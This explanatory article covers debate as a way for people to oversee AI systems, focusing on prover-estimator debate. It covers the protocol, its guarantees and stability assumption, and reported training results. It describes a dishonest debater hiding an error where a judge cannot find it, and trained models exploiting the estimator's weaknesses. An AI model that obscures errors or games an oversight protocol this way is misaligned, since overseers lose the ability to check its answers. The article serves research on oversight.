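In debate, as first proposed in 2018, one AI defends an answer by splitting it into smaller claims, and an opposing AI picks the claim it thinks is false. They repeat this until a person can judge the claim that remains. The weakness is that a dishonest debater can hide an error where nobody can find it.

Suppose the debater claims that a huge number x is prime. A quick standard test shows that it isn't, but no known method finds its factors in a reasonable time. The debater divides the numbers from 2 to √x into 100 ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor of x. The opponent knows that one of these claims is false but can only guess which, and will usually pick a true one and lose.

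Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change what the opponent has to do. One model, the prover, answers the question and splits it into parts. The other, the estimator, only assigns probabilities:

1. The prover gives its answer and the estimator states a probability. The prover receives a small reward, which is larger on average the more the estimator agrees.
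2. The prover says whether the estimator's latest probability is too high, too low or about right, then splits the claim into parts.
3. The estimator assigns probabilities to the parts and to their combinations. These imply a new probability for the whole claim. If it differs from the earlier one in the direction the prover predicted, the prover gains the difference on average. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses it.
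4. The prover picks one part, and the two models repeat the second and third steps on it. In the last round, a person's verdict on a small claim replaces the implied probability.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains, and later rounds have more weight. Suppose the estimator gives "the program never damages the file" a probability of 0.6, and the prover says this is too low. The prover splits the claim into one part about the disk code and one about the network code. If the estimator gives each part 0.9 and treats them as independent, the implied probability is 0.81, and the prover gains 0.21 times the weight of that round.

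With the 100 ranges, the estimator can give the whole claim a probability of 0 and each range 99%. A prover that picks a range blindly and says "too low" gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the remaining one, so on average it gains nothing. The estimator no longer has to find the error. The example also shows that a claim can be certainly false even when each of its parts is 99% likely to be true.

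### What the guarantee assumes

The main theorem has two halves. Let d be the number of times the models split a claim, and let ρ measure how sensitive the prover's argument is to errors in its parts.

- An honest prover that can answer every part, and whose argument is stable enough, earns at least 1/ρ<sup>d+1</sup> on average against any estimator.
- For every prover, there is an estimator that limits its average earnings to P(the prover's answer is right)/ρ<sup>d+1</sup> + η. The margin η can be as small as one likes if the estimator has enough computing power.

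The prover therefore earns most by answering correctly. It will be right on almost all questions if training finds the best prover while the estimator keeps adapting to it, and if almost all questions have a stable argument the prover can find. This result is an average over many questions, so the prover could still be wrong about any particular file.

Stability means that if each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the whole has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. A claim that needs all of its 100 parts to hold has a ρ of 100, because a 1% risk in each part can add up to certain failure. With two splits, the honest prover's guaranteed earnings are 1/64 when ρ is 4 and 1/1,000,000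 when ρ is 100.

This is a problem in the server example, because the claim "the program never deletes the file" usually depends on every part of the program. The prover would have to supply overlapping evidence, such as many tests that each cover several parts. If it can't, the protocol may reject a correct argument. Instability doesn't help an incorrect argument pass, because the second half of the theorem does not assume stability. The overseer can therefore lose a useful program, and should not take a rejection as evidence that the program is dangerous.

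The definition of stability has already led to an error in the main theorem of an earlier version of the paper. Three researchers who then joined as authors found and fixed the error. The corrected version is from July 2026.

The estimator may also need much more computing power than the prover. The bound on its size grows at least eightfold with every part added to a split, so a split into 100 parts at once would be infeasible. The proof that a suitable estimator exists doesn't show how to build one. It starts with rough probabilities and corrects them wherever the prover could distinguish them from the truth, which requires knowing the truth. In effect, the prover searches for biases that an overseer testing calibration would otherwise have to list in advance. Only training can show whether a real estimator learns to remove them.

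*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports that in the first attempt at such training, the models settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or into exchanges that conveyed no information. Beth Barnes, who described the problem of hidden errors in 2020, praised the theory in a comment on the post that announced it, *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025). But she did not think the theory should much change anyone's view of whether hidden errors are a problem for methods that split claims into parts.

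Like the grader in a calibration test, the person who judges the last claim in a debate can be wrong, and nothing in the debate reveals the mistake.

Other forms of debate have given better results. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with advice from a single model on problems in code, logic and mathematics. Debate led to better judgements, but only if the judge was above a certain level of ability. An overseer would first need questions with known answers to find out whether it is above that level.
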